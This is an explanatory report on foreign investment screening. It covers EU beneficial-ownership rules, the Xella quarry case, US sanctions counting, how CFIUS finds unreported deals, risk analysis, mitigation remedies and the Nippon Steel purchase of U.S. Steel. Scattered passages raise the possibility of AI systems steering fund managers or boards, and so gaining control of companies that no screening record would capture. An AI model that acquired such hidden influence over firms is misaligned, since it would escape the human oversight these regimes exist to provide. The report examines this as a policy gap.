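If officials can't identify any natural person, the beneficial owner is instead a legal person, entity or trust that owns or controls the investor or the target, or ultimately benefits. Recital 19, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says to use the one at the highest identifiable level of the chain, and cites publicly traded companies as a case where this may be necessary.

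The three descriptions can apply to different people. In a trust, the trustee controls the shares and the beneficiaries receive the money, and the definition covers both. According to Recital 19, a foreign investor may also be a front for somebody else, or may act under coercion from others who can influence the investment. A front fits the third description well, but coercion fits less easily, because a person who gives in to a threat isn't obviously investing on behalf of whoever made it. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but aren't binding by themselves, so the authorities and the courts will decide how far a coercer counts as a beneficial owner.

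Under Recital 49, authorities should also examine whether a foreign government or non-state actor could gain influence over the target through an investor. Shareholders or directors might transmit that influence through personal relationships, personal or political pressure, threats, or "other manipulative or deceptive practices". No shareholder agreement would record this, so an official who suspected it would need testimony, intercepted messages or a pattern of decisions that made no commercial sense for the company.

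An unclear ownership structure can count against an investor. Article 2(8) defines an "opaque ownership structure" as an arrangement that hides who owns or controls an entity, or makes this unclear or hard to find out, through complex legal structures, many layers, nominee shareholders or similar devices. Authorities must consider such a structure when they judge the risk, though the regulation doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The definition doesn't require intent to conceal, so a fund that added layers to reduce its taxes could meet it and would have a reason to give officials a clear chart of its ownership.

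None of this enlarges the set of deals that a member state has to screen. As A&O Shearman points out in an article on what the regulation means for investment funds, that set depends on whether the investor is foreign or is an EU subsidiary that a foreign investor controls, and neither definition mentions beneficial ownership. Beneficial ownership affects what the authorities must disclose to each other and how they assess risk. A state must also notify the others of a purchase in a sector where prior approval is compulsory if the beneficial owner is under EU sanctions, or if an earlier investment involving that owner failed to get approval. A company can't treat a reorganisation as purely internal, and so exempt, if it changes the beneficial owner.

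A French fund with a French manager might raise most of its money from one family in the Gulf. The family would be a beneficial owner because it ultimately benefits, but the regulation doesn't require France to screen the fund's purchases unless the family or another foreign investor controls the fund.

### The gravel pit

A dispute over a quarry showed how much depends on how far up the ownership chain the law reaches. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building materials, wanted to buy Janes és Társa, a Hungarian company that dug gravel, sand and clay. A German company owned Xella, a Luxembourg company owned the German one, and a Bermuda company indirectly owned the Luxembourg one. An Irish national was at the top of the chain. The Hungarian minister for innovation and technology blocked the purchase, arguing that indirect ownership from Bermuda would put the region's supply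 of building materials at risk in the longer term.

The case for the prohibition was weak on the facts. The quarry company had 20.77 per cent of the regional market and 0.52 per cent of the national one, and Xella already bought about 90 per cent of its output, according to CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ Gives Its Judgment in the Xella Case*. In July 2023 the EU's highest court found the prohibition incompatible with freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to set up and buy businesses across the Union. Only a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society can justify such a restriction. The press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023), counts the supply of petroleum, telecommunications and energy as such an interest, but not the supply of gravel.

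The ruling on scope mattered more for other deals. The court held that the 2019 regulation applied only to investments by companies from outside the Union, and that having a controlling parent in Bermuda didn't make a Hungarian buyer a non-Union company. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check Out My Gravel Pit* (2023) notes that the regulation can still apply in cases of circumvention, but describes these as exceptional. A foreign investor that already had a subsidiary in the Union could therefore use it to buy a sensitive company without falling under the regulation. Many member states screened such purchases under their own laws, which the judgment left open to challenge.

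The new regulation closes this gap by covering investments made through "a foreign investor's subsidiary in the Union", meaning an EU company that a foreign investor directly or indirectly controls. The European Parliament and Council reason that a controlling investor has the same power over the target whether it buys directly or through a subsidiary. After January 2028, the regulation would cover a purchase like Xella's in a state that had chosen to screen quarries, because the buyer has a Bermuda parent. The Irish ultimate owner wouldn't change that, because any company organised under the law of a non-EU country is a foreign investor, whoever owns it. The European test is cruder than the American one, which exempts a foreign company if Americans ultimately own and control it. Hungary would probably still lose, because the regulation keeps the requirement of a serious threat to a fundamental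 interest.

### Investors who only supply money

National authorities disagree about whether to look behind a fund's manager. A&O Shearman's comparison covers six countries.

Spain and France normally stop at the fund's manager when they trace control. Spanish law treats the fund's manager or controlling entity, and whoever is behind it, as the investor. Limited partners don't count if they have no governance rights and no privileged access to the target's information. A 2019 French order requires documents that identify the fund managers in a chain and the people who control them, but doesn't require the names of limited partners.

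German officials examine the whole chain, including limited partners. A passive investor from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association could be enough to bring a deal under review. Belgium takes a similar approach and considers where the ultimate owners live.

Nationality plays no part in deciding whether a company has to file under the Dutch system, which covers every investor in its critical sectors, including Dutch ones. Companies that file must then disclose on the form whether any state has a direct or indirect interest in the buyer, even an interest that gives it no control, and officials may ask about limited partners.

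Spanish and French practice fits the idea that control means making decisions. Passive investors make none, and a large fund may have hundreds of them. The argument for the German practice is that money can bring influence that isn't written into any contract. If one investor supplies most of a fund's capital, the manager will want that investor's money for the next fund too, and may follow the investor's wishes without being told. A&O Shearman expects the new regulation to leave most of these differences in place.

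### Counting to 50 per cent

Other parts of the American government trace ownership by calculating percentages. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, extends them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by parties on its main sanctions list. The Commerce Department's export restrictions traditionally applied only to the names on its lists, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. A blacklisted company could therefore place orders through an unlisted subsidiary.

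In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted an "affiliates rule", which Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes as modelled on OFAC's. It took effect on 29 September. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the bureau suspended the rule from 10 November, after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, and that China in exchange suspended its new export controls on rare earths. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, so the rule is still suspended in early December 2026.

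Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, explains the counting method in its *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*. Exporters add up the stakes of all listed owners, so a firm is restricted if one listed company owns 35 per cent of it and another owns 15 per cent. The count then starts again at the next level. If that firm owns half of another, the second firm is also restricted, although the two listed companies' combined economic share in it is only 25 per cent. Control without ownership doesn't count, and restrictions pass down to subsidiaries but never up to parents. The affiliates rule treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more checks.

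### One chain, two answers

The two methods can give different results for the same company. Suppose Northgate, a state-owned foreign conglomerate, and Meridian, a foreign bank, are on the sanctions list. A chain of four companies connects them to Dogwood, a robot-parts maker in Ohio.

| Company | Who holds it | Control test | 50 per cent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a holding company | Northgate has 40 per cent and appoints four of seven directors; scattered investors have the rest | Northgate controls it | Not restricted |
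| Birch, a fund manager in Luxembourg | Alder has 60 per cent; Birch's staff have 40 per cent | Northgate controls it through Alder | Not restricted |
| Cedar, a Cayman fund | Birch has 2 per cent and sole authority as general partner; Meridian has 60 per cent as a passive limited partner; pension funds have 38 per cent | Northgate controls it through Birch | Restricted, because of Meridian |
| Dogwood | Cedar has 100 per cent | Northgate controls it through Cedar | Restricted, because of Cedar |

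Both methods flag Dogwood, but they identify different parties as the concern. The control test leads to Northgate, whose economic share in Dogwood is 40 per cent of 60 per cent of 2 per cent, or less than half of one per cent. This result follows the partnership example in eCFR's *Control*, where a general partner with a 2 per cent stake has sole control of the fund. The 50 per cent count misses Northgate at the first link and instead identifies Meridian, which owns most of the fund but makes no decisions.

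If Meridian sells a quarter of its stake to the pension funds, its share falls to 45 per cent. Cedar and Dogwood then both pass the count, even though Northgate's power has not changed. If Northgate instead sells its shares in Alder and gives up its board seats, no listed party controls Dogwood, but Dogwood is still restricted under the count.

Moving Birch's office to Boston would put Cedar's principal place of business in the United States, but Cedar would still be a foreign person because Northgate controls it. A French official who followed the usual practice would trace Birch's owners up to Northgate and leave Meridian out, while a German official would look at both.

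The two methods serve different purposes, so neither is simply better. Sanctions are meant to keep money from the people on the list, and 60 per cent of Dogwood's profits would go to Meridian. Screening is about who can decide what Dogwood makes and whom it supplies. Thousands of exporters also have to apply the Commerce rule, and they can often get a list of shareholders but can't demand to see a private agreement about Alder's board. They can apply a rule based on shareholdings, but a careful owner can avoid it by stopping at 49 per cent.

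### Where the trail breaks

Both methods assume that somebody knows who holds each stake, but nominees can hide this. A nominee holds shares in their own name for someone else, which is legal in many countries and common among brokers. The register then correctly lists the legal owner but omits the person who gives the instructions. One way to look for that person is to trace the funding. When an EU state notifies the others of a deal, it must describe the funding and its source as well as the ownership structure.

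Circular ownership is a harder problem. Suppose a company called Elm owns 60 per cent of another, Fir, and Fir owns 60 per cent of Elm. A founder holds the other 40 per cent of Elm, and the public holds the other 40 per cent of Fir. An official who traces Elm's majority owner arrives at Fir, and then at Elm again. The official can still work out the economic shares. If e is the founder's ultimate share of Elm and f the founder's share of Fir, then e = 0.4 + 0.6f and f = 0.6e, which gives 62.5 per cent of Elm and 37.5 per cent of Fir. But the founder can't win a vote in either company. Elm's directors cast the majority of votes in Fir, and Fir's directors cast the majority in Elm, so the two boards can keep each other in office without owning any shares. Some company laws forbid this. Delaware, for example, doesn't let a majority-owned subsidiary vote its parent's shares. Where such a ring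 is possible, the EU's fallback doesn't help much, because neither company is at the highest level.

Information about who controls a company is often missing. Under the EU regulation, a state may demand it from anyone in the investor's or the target's chain of control, who normally has 15 days to answer. The state may also ask other member states to gather it from people or companies in their territory. If it still can't get the information, it must tell the other states why, and they may comment based on the information they have. If the Commerce rule returns, an exporter who knows that listed parties own part of a foreign customer would have to find out how much they own, and get a licence before selling if it can't.

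Ownership registers could fill some of these gaps, but the United States has largely abandoned its own. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, who owned at least 25 per cent of them or exercised substantial control. The register would have recorded some people who had power without shares. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, whoever owns it. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. If a foreign owner forms a Delaware company and buys through it, FinCEN no longer receives a report of who owns or controls that company. CFIUS can still ask the parties to a deal, but only if it knows about the deal.

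The EU kept its registers of beneficial owners, but in 2022 its Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to the general public. Authorities still have access, and a 2024 law extends it to others who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists. Britain's register of people with significant control is public, but for years companies supplied the entries and nobody routinely checked them. Compulsory identity checks began in November 2025.

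Better registers would still record only the kinds of owner and controller that the law recognises. Under the American definition of a foreign person, the chain ends with a national, a government or an entity, and under the 50 per cent rules it ends with a name on a list. The European definition comes closest to identifying whose instructions an investor follows, because it covers the person behind a front. But that person must be a human being or, if officials can't find one, a legal person, entity or trust. If a fund manager did whatever an AI system proposed, the chain on the official form would still end with the manager or the manager's owners.

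## Finding deals that nobody reported

Officials can trace a buyer's owners only after they learn of the deal. CFIUS usually learns of deals from the companies themselves. In 2025 it reviewed 140 declarations, the short form of filing, only 51 of which were mandatory, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The committee can also open a review on its own initiative, known as a call-in, but its staff have to find the deal first.

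### Why companies file when they don't have to

A company that files voluntarily spends weeks or months on the process and discloses a good deal of private information in the hope of getting safe harbour. Even if it gets safe harbour, CFIUS can reopen the deal over a misstatement or a material violation of a mitigation agreement.

Filing doesn't always earn this protection. By HSF Kramer's count, CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations from 2025 and asked for a full notice on 36. On another 11, it told the companies it couldn't reach a conclusion, a reply lawyers call the "shrug". Those companies may complete their deals, but without a safe harbour.

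Voluntary filing works best for investors with little to hide. An investor who is sure that CFIUS would refuse the deal gains nothing by filing. If this investor thinks an unreported deal has a one in ten chance of being discovered and ending in a forced sale, not filing is the better choice unless the forced sale would cost more than nine times what keeping the company is worth. So voluntary filing is probably least likely to bring in the deals that CFIUS most wants to see.

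### Deals that companies must report

Mandatory filing is meant to address part of this problem. It applies only to deals involving TID businesses (companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data), and the parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

Besides the rule for buyers with foreign government backing, eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* has one for critical technology. The American company and the buyer must file if the company would need a government licence to export its technology to the buyer, or to anyone with a large enough voting stake in the buyer. In one example, exports to the country where the buyer has its headquarters need no licence, but a citizen of a second country, to which exports do need one, owns 25 per cent of the buyer's voting shares. The companies must file, even though the buyer could have ordered the technology without a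 licence.

The filing requirement has exceptions, including one for funds that an American general partner manages exclusively. Such a fund can buy 10 per cent of a critical technology company and appoint a director without filing. But if one of its foreign limited partners also receives the company's technical information, that partner's indirect stake requires a filing. Companies judge whether a technology is critical as of a fixed date, usually the date they sign. If the government adds the product to its list of controlled weapons between signing and closing, they have no duty to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal.

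All this depends on companies assessing themselves honestly and correctly. In 2025 CFIUS formally found twice that companies had broken the filing rule. It also received voluntary disclosures of other possible violations, some of which it is still investigating.

### What CFIUS can call in

Any member of the committee can set off a call-in by having reason to believe that a deal falls within CFIUS's powers and may raise security concerns. The deal can be pending or complete, but it has to be a "covered transaction". FindLaw reproduces the definition, which has four parts:

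- a transaction that could give a foreign person control of an American business
- a covered investment in a TID business, which brings no control
- a change in the rights of a foreign person who already has an investment in the business, if the change could lead to either of these results
- any other transaction, transfer, agreement or arrangement with a structure "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the law

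Separate rules cover some purchases of land.

CFIUS can review a change in a foreign investor's rights even when no shares change hands. For example, a foreign company might own 10 per cent of an American one without controlling it, and later receive the right to appoint its chief executive and chief technical officer. Such a change is hard to find because merger databases record purchases, and it might appear only in an amended shareholder agreement in a lawyer's files.

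The evasion rule covers purchases made through fronts. In the regulation's example, a foreign company that wants to avoid review sends money to a US citizen, who informally agrees to buy all the shares of an American business on the company's behalf. As with other nominees, the share register wouldn't reveal the foreign company's role, but the source of the money might.

Several smaller rules close other loopholes. According to CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, CFIUS can review a sale from one foreign owner to another. It can also review the purchase of a factory's assets a week after production stopped, if the buyer also gets the staff, know-how and customer relationships. Deals arising from a bankruptcy are covered too.

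### The search

The Treasury's Office of Investment Security leads the search for non-notified transactions, which are unreported deals that may fall under CFIUS's powers. The sources CFIUS lists for 2025 include referrals between agencies, public tips, classified reporting, media reports, self-disclosures, notifications from Congress and commercial databases. The Treasury publishes an email address for tips. When a deal looks both reviewable and risky, staff may contact the companies with questions and then ask them to file.

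In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions. It investigated 90 of them to decide which deserved an official inquiry, opened inquiries into 62 and requested filings in nine. In two more cases the companies filed after staff contacted them but before any formal request. About one inquiry in six led to a filing, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the transactions initially identified.

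According to CFIUS's earlier annual reports, the committee considered 117 non-notified deals in 2020 and requested 17 filings. The figures were 135 and eight in 2021, 84 and 11 in 2022, and 60 and 13 in 2023. The categories have changed a little, so the comparison is rough. Part of the decline in deals considered may come from a shrinking backlog. The law firm Freshfields suggests in *Jupiter's Chinese Orbit CFIUS Calls Five Years Later* that the committee has largely finished with unreported Chinese investments from before 2020, when the Treasury set up its enforcement office.

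These figures don't measure how many risky deals CFIUS missed. Nine requests could mean that few unreported deals were dangerous, or that the dangerous ones were well hidden. An increase would be just as ambiguous, because either better searching or worse behaviour could cause it.

A standard way to estimate how many deals went unfound is to compare two independent searches. Suppose tips revealed 40 risky deals and commercial databases revealed 50, with 20 on both lists. The databases caught half of the deals that the tips revealed. If they catch half of all risky deals, there are about 100, and the two searches found 70 of them and missed about 30. CFIUS doesn't publish how many deals came from each source or how often the sources overlapped. Even with those numbers, the estimate would probably be too low, because a buyer who hides well tends to escape both searches.

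### Three deals found late

In June 2022 MineOne, a group of companies under majority Chinese ownership, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which is home to Minuteman III nuclear missiles. MineOne then installed specialised computers there to mine cryptocurrency. According to the presidential order *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024), the deal was filed with CFIUS only after its staff had followed up a public tip. The order, issued on 13 May 2024, about 23 months after the purchase, required MineOne to sell the land and remove its equipment.

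The tip reportedly came from Microsoft, which runs a data centre nearby, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*. Anybody driving past could have seen the site, but CFIUS needed a tip from a neighbour in a similar business to learn who owned it.

Suirui, a Chinese company, completed its purchase of Jupiter Systems, a California maker of video technology that US government agencies use, on 28 February 2020. More than five years later, on 8 July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell it (*President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems*, 2025). Freshfields points out that the purchase was not only unreported to CFIUS but apparently kept secret, which suggests that Suirui wanted to avoid notice by Jupiter's customers and possibly by CFIUS. The firm also thinks CFIUS would have been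 unlikely to approve the deal in 2020. The safe harbour has no appeal for this kind of investor. How the purchase was discovered doesn't appear to be public.

HieFo's purchase from Emcore was much smaller. On 30 April 2024 HieFo, a Delaware corporation controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought Emcore's digital chip business, including a semiconductor factory. It paid $2.92 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blocks HieFo from acquiring Emcore chip assets over national security concerns* (2026), so a search that skipped small deals would have missed the purchase. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* ordered HieFo to sell the assets on 2 January 2026, 20 months after closing. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* credits the non-notified team, whose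 investigation came before HieFo's filing, but doesn't mention what led the team to the deal.

By then Emcore had a new owner. Emcore says in a statement on its website, *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*, that Velocity One bought it in February 2025 and that the previous board and managers had made the sale to HieFo. Investigators who come to a deal late may find that the people who negotiated it have left.

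These intervals include the staff's questions, the filing and the review as well as the time a deal stayed hidden, so officials knew about each deal some months before the order. The delays are still long for anyone who hopes to use ownership findings as a warning. If robots doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest they might at first, a fleet would grow about threefold in HieFo's 20 months and about fortyfold in Suirui's 64. The three cases are public only because they reached the President. When CFIUS finds a deal late and the companies agree to conditions or sell, the case normally stays confidential.

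### How long a call-in stays possible

The American power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer notes. European governments will have time limits. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), if an investment falls within a state's screening law but didn't need prior approval, the state must be able to call it in for at least 15 months after completion, and may allow itself up to five years. If the investment did need approval and the investor didn't file, or filed only after closing, the minimum is 24 months and the regulation sets no maximum. In both cases the authority must open the review and reach its decision within the window.

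Applying these limits to the time that the American cases took gives a sense of how tight they are:

| Case | Months from closing to order | 15-month minimum | Five-year maximum | 24-month minimum for unfiled deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HieFo and Emcore | 20 | Too late | In time | In time |
| MineOne | 23 | Too late | In time | In time, barely |
| Suirui and Jupiter | 64 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

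A state could still review a deal like Suirui's if the buyer had needed approval and the state had set a review window much longer than 24 months.

Time limits give honest investors certainty, but they also change the incentive to file. In the United States, a buyer can protect a completed deal only by taking it to CFIUS. In Europe, the buyer of a company outside the compulsory sectors can get much the same protection by not reporting the deal and waiting for the time limit to pass. Britain limits this with two deadlines. The government must act within six months of becoming aware of a deal and within five years of its completion, but the five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer had a duty to notify.

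The EU regulation partly makes up for the deadlines by getting more people to look for deals. Authorities must publish contact details so that companies, trade unions and civil society groups can report an investment in confidence. Another member state may also send comments about a deal that the host country never shared, up to 15 months after completion. The host must consider the comments, but may decide not to screen the deal if it later explains why in writing. The regulation doesn't apply to investments completed by 17 January 2028.

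### New factories

A foreign company that builds a factory from scratch usually falls outside CFIUS's powers. In the regulation's example of a greenfield investment, a foreign company arranges financing, builds a plant, buys supplies and technology, hires staff and sets up a subsidiary to hold it all. This isn't a covered control transaction, because the company hasn't acquired an existing American business.

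The order of events can determine whether a foreign investor has acquired an American business. If Americans have already incorporated a start-up, hired people, drawn up business plans and rented an office, a foreign investor who then takes control has acquired a business, however small. CFIUS's power to review a joint venture can depend on what the American partner contributes. Suppose an American company contributes land and equipment that don't amount to a business, its foreign partner contributes money, managers and technical staff, and each owns half. CFIUS can't review that venture under the control rules. It can if the American company adds enough intellectual property and other intangible assets for its contribution to count as a business.

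MineOne's site was also a new build, and CFIUS had authority over it because of where the land was. Willkie's *CFIUS Update President Biden Prohibits Chinese Acquisition of Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024) describes the order as the first presidential prohibition based on the committee's real estate powers. These cover land near military and other sensitive government sites, ports and airports. CFIUS would normally have had no authority over the same computers in an industrial park far from any of these, whoever owned them.

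In the EU, each member state decides whether its screening law covers greenfield investments, such as new plants. A state that leaves them out cannot call in an unreported one, because the call-in power covers only investments within its own screening law. If another member state is worried about a new plant there, it can send comments, but the host country can reply that the plant is outside its law.

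There is a case for screening new plants less strictly than acquisitions. Buying a company can give a foreign owner technology and customers that the country already has, while a new plant adds to what is there, and governments often compete to attract one. That argument is much weaker if the new capacity is itself the danger. The build-up that Davidson and Hadshar describe would consist largely of new factories, where both systems have the least power to ask who is behind the work.

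### Influence that leaves no date

Every route into a review requires an event. The European time limits run from "completion", which European Union law defines as the moment when the parties meet the last condition for the investment. The American power has no deadline, but it requires a transaction or a change in rights.

Suppose a foreign investor buys 8 per cent of a machine-tool maker in 2029, with no special rights. Over the next six years it becomes the company's largest customer and then its main lender. The company's directors start to call the investor before making important decisions. No one amends a contract to give the investor a say, and no one intends to evade the law. American regulators would find that the investor had gained influence but no new rights. The loans could matter if their terms gave it such rights, but ordinary loans don't. In Europe, if the purchase didn't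 need approval, the longest possible window for reviewing it closed in 2034, so even an accurate tip in 2035 would come too late.

A shift in control would be even harder to date at a company whose directors gradually stop questioning an AI system's proposals, because there might not be a first purchase to count from. Searching merger databases wouldn't help, and reporters rarely cover routine board meetings. Intelligence reports and tips from insiders, such as a finance director who notices that nobody has turned down a proposal for a year, are the CFIUS sources most likely to pick up such a change. But an insider would need to know that this was worth reporting, and no screening authority currently asks for it.

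## Judging the danger and setting conditions

Once CFIUS has found a deal and worked out who would control the company, it can review the deal and must decide whether that control would be dangerous. Usually it wouldn't be. A Canadian pension fund that buys every share of an American parcel company clearly controls it, but CFIUS may have no reason to object. CFIUS reports that in 2025 it cleared 67 per cent of its cases within the 30 days allowed for a declaration or the first 45 days of a full notice, not counting days lost to funding lapses.

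### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Under section 800.102 of its rules, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis*, CFIUS can't suspend a deal, refer it to the President or impose conditions without first analysing the risk. The analysis must include credible evidence and cover three things, which CFIUS defines in its published risk framework:

- threat, which depends on the foreign person's intent and capability to take action that impairs national security
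- vulnerability, meaning how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm
- consequence, meaning the harm that could reasonably result if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability

The danger of a deal depends on both the threat from the buyer and the vulnerability of the target, so the same buyer can be harmless in one deal and dangerous in another. Suppose a state-owned company with close ties to a hostile army bids for an American biscuit maker. The threat may be high, but there is little to exploit. If the same company bids for the only American factory that makes a certain submarine bearing, it could copy the design, tamper with the product or stop deliveries, and the navy would have no other supplier. A buyer from a friendly country would pose a much smaller threat, but officials might still want conditions because losing the factory would be just as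 serious.

The MineOne case shows how threat, vulnerability and consequence combine. The threat was based on the buyers' Chinese ownership, the vulnerability came from the site's location within a mile of a nuclear missile base, and the feared consequence was surveillance of the base. The cryptocurrency business had little bearing on the assessment.

The rules contain no formula for combining the three. CFIUS must also find that other laws don't give the government adequate power to deal with the problem. If export controls already stop a buyer from sending a design abroad, for example, that risk alone may not justify conditions.

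CFIUS staff have sorted the most common dangers into eight categories: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. Most involve an owner who spies, steals or sabotages, but an owner with no hostile purpose can threaten supply assurance by closing an unprofitable plant.

### Country and record as evidence of intent

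Officials can assess a buyer's capability from its money, staff and technology. Intent is harder to assess because a buyer who means harm won't admit it, so CFIUS relies largely on the buyer's country and past conduct. Its annual report lists kinds of investor that raise concern, including those controlled by a foreign government, those from countries with a poor record on the spread of weapons, and those with a history of doing business in sanctioned countries. It also includes investors that buy several companies in one sensitive sector or supply chain, and those with significant ties to third parties who might do harm. The statute also lists the country's cooperation against terrorism and the chance that it will pass on military technology.

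The 2025 figures suggest that the investor's country makes a difference. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, the most from any country. But when CFIUS counted each deal only once, the leading countries were Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Chinese deals must therefore have been withdrawn and refiled more often, which usually happens when the committee has found a risk and the companies need time to consider its terms. The figures can't show whether the cause was the buyers' nationality or the businesses they chose.

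Under the EU's 2019 regulation, authorities could consider whether a foreign government controlled the investor, including through significant funding, whether the investor had already been involved in activities affecting a member state's security, and whether there was a serious risk that it engaged in crime. Under the European Commission's 2024 proposal for a replacement, they would also consider whether the investor was pursuing another country's policy goals or helping to build up its military, whether it was under EU sanctions, and whether a member state had refused one of its earlier investments or attached conditions to it. Article 19(2) of the regulation adopted in 2026 contains the investor-related factors.

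An investor's home country and record are reasonable substitutes for knowledge of its intent, because governments can order their companies to do things and past behaviour is some guide to future behaviour. But they are crude. A Chinese founder who wants nothing to do with Beijing starts under suspicion, while a Dutch investor with a clean record and a bad purpose may not attract any. An AI system that controlled a company would have no home country, and a new one would have no record, so an authority would need other evidence of intent.

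### Separating ownership from control

If CFIUS finds a risk, it can set conditions meant to remove the dangerous part of the investor's power and leave the rest of the deal alone. The conditions must be reasonably calculated to work, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. The main remedies differ in how much power they take from the investor.

| Remedy | What the investor keeps | What it gives up |
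|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Ownership and control of the business | Access to named technology, data, sites or contracts |
| Security director or security committee | Ownership and most business decisions | Its say over security matters |
| Passivity undertaking | Its shares and their profits | Board seats, and any attempt to influence the company |
| Proxy agreement | Its shares, their profits and a say over a few major events | Nearly all its votes, which approved US citizens cast |
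| Voting trust | The profits and a say over a few major events | Its votes and legal title to the shares, which trustees hold |
| Forced sale | The sale price | Everything else |

Proxy agreements and voting trusts are common where a foreign parent owns an American company that does classified work for the government. The proxy holders run the company as if they owned it, but the parent normally keeps the right to approve events such as a sale of the business, a merger or a bankruptcy filing. These rights overlap with the minority protections that don't count as control under the American test, so a proxy agreement leaves a sole owner with powers similar to those of a cautious minority investor.

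A security director has a narrower job. The director is a US citizen, approved by the government, who joins the board and oversees matters such as who may enter a laboratory or see a defence contract. The foreign owner can still choose the other directors, set the budget and replace the chief executive. This arrangement suits a company where the danger is confined to one department.

Conditions can also be detailed. In 2025 they included separating computer networks, keeping certain equipment in the United States, restricting who could hold particular jobs, and telling the government before data moved to a new location. Some companies promised to keep supplying the government for a set period. Others had to clear visits by foreign nationals in advance, or restrict communication between the American business and its investor.

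Outside monitors and auditors check whether the company is obeying the conditions but take no power away from the investor. The company normally pays them, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Some agreements require them to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. Proxy holders have a similar problem because the owner usually proposes the candidates for the government to approve.

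All these arrangements need someone inside the company who will act against the owner's wishes when necessary. Officials can't read every email between a factory in Ohio and its parent in Shanghai, so they depend on a security officer to refuse requests for drawings and report them.

### How often CFIUS imposes conditions

In 2025 CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 transactions, 207 through notices and 140 through declarations. A deal that companies withdrew and refiled counts twice. The committee adopted measures or conditions on 25 of the notices, or about 12 per cent. In 15 cases, a mitigation agreement allowed the deal to go ahead. The others included abandoned deals in which CFIUS wanted protection until the investor was out.

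Outright prohibition is rare. Presidents issued nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, about one for every 250. Two of the nine decisions, the orders against Suirui and HieFo, concerned notices filed in 2025. The HieFo order came in January 2026 but is included because CFIUS counts decisions by the year the notice was filed.

Three or four buyers gave up in private for every one that a President publicly stopped. Companies withdrew 61 of the 2025 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the companies rejected its terms.

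Conditions last for years, so officials must monitor many more agreements than they sign in a year. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. On a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and test the controls on doors and computers. At the 2025 rate, they would visit each company about once every six years.

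The funding lapses and staff shortages that CFIUS describes may explain much of the fall in visits. Visits are also only one of several checks, since companies send regular reports and must disclose violations. But the reports and disclosures rely mostly on information from the company or from people it pays.

Penalties can be large. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, the American phone company that Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, for breaking a 2018 agreement. The company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and been slow to report some incidents. Later that year, the US Treasury raised the maximum penalty for breaking an agreement from $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, to at least $5 million per violation. Still, CFIUS says many breaches bring no penalty, and it prefers to work with the company to correct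 them.

### U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel of Pittsburgh for about $14 billion. Nippon Steel would own every share, so no one disputed that it would control the company. The argument over whether the deal was dangerous began long before CFIUS finished its review.

Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, promised in early 2024 to block the purchase. President Biden said in March that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned. The steelworkers' union opposed the deal, and Pennsylvania was one of the most closely contested states in that year's election.

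According to press reports, the main worry inside CFIUS was that Nippon Steel, which had mills in other countries, might cut American production when that suited its business, leaving less steel for transport and construction. This doesn't fit the definition of threat well, because a company that closes an unprofitable blast furnace may weaken national security without intending to. It works better as an argument about consequences, in which domestic steel matters so much that even a small chance of losing capacity is serious.

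Nippon Steel made several promises, including an American majority on the board and, near the end, a government veto over cuts in production capacity. On 23 December 2024 the committee told Biden that it couldn't agree on whether the promises were enough. Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025, and the two companies sued.

The White House amended the prohibition on 13 June 2025, after a new review that Trump had ordered in April. The amendment allowed the purchase if the companies signed a national security agreement, and the deal closed five days later. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, keep U.S. Steel's headquarters in Pittsburgh, and appoint an American chief executive and a majority-American board.

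U.S. Steel also issued a golden share to the government. It pays no dividend, but it lets the President appoint one director. The company also needs the President's consent to reduce the promised investment, change its name, move its headquarters or legal seat, send production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. These rights belong to Trump while he is President and then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

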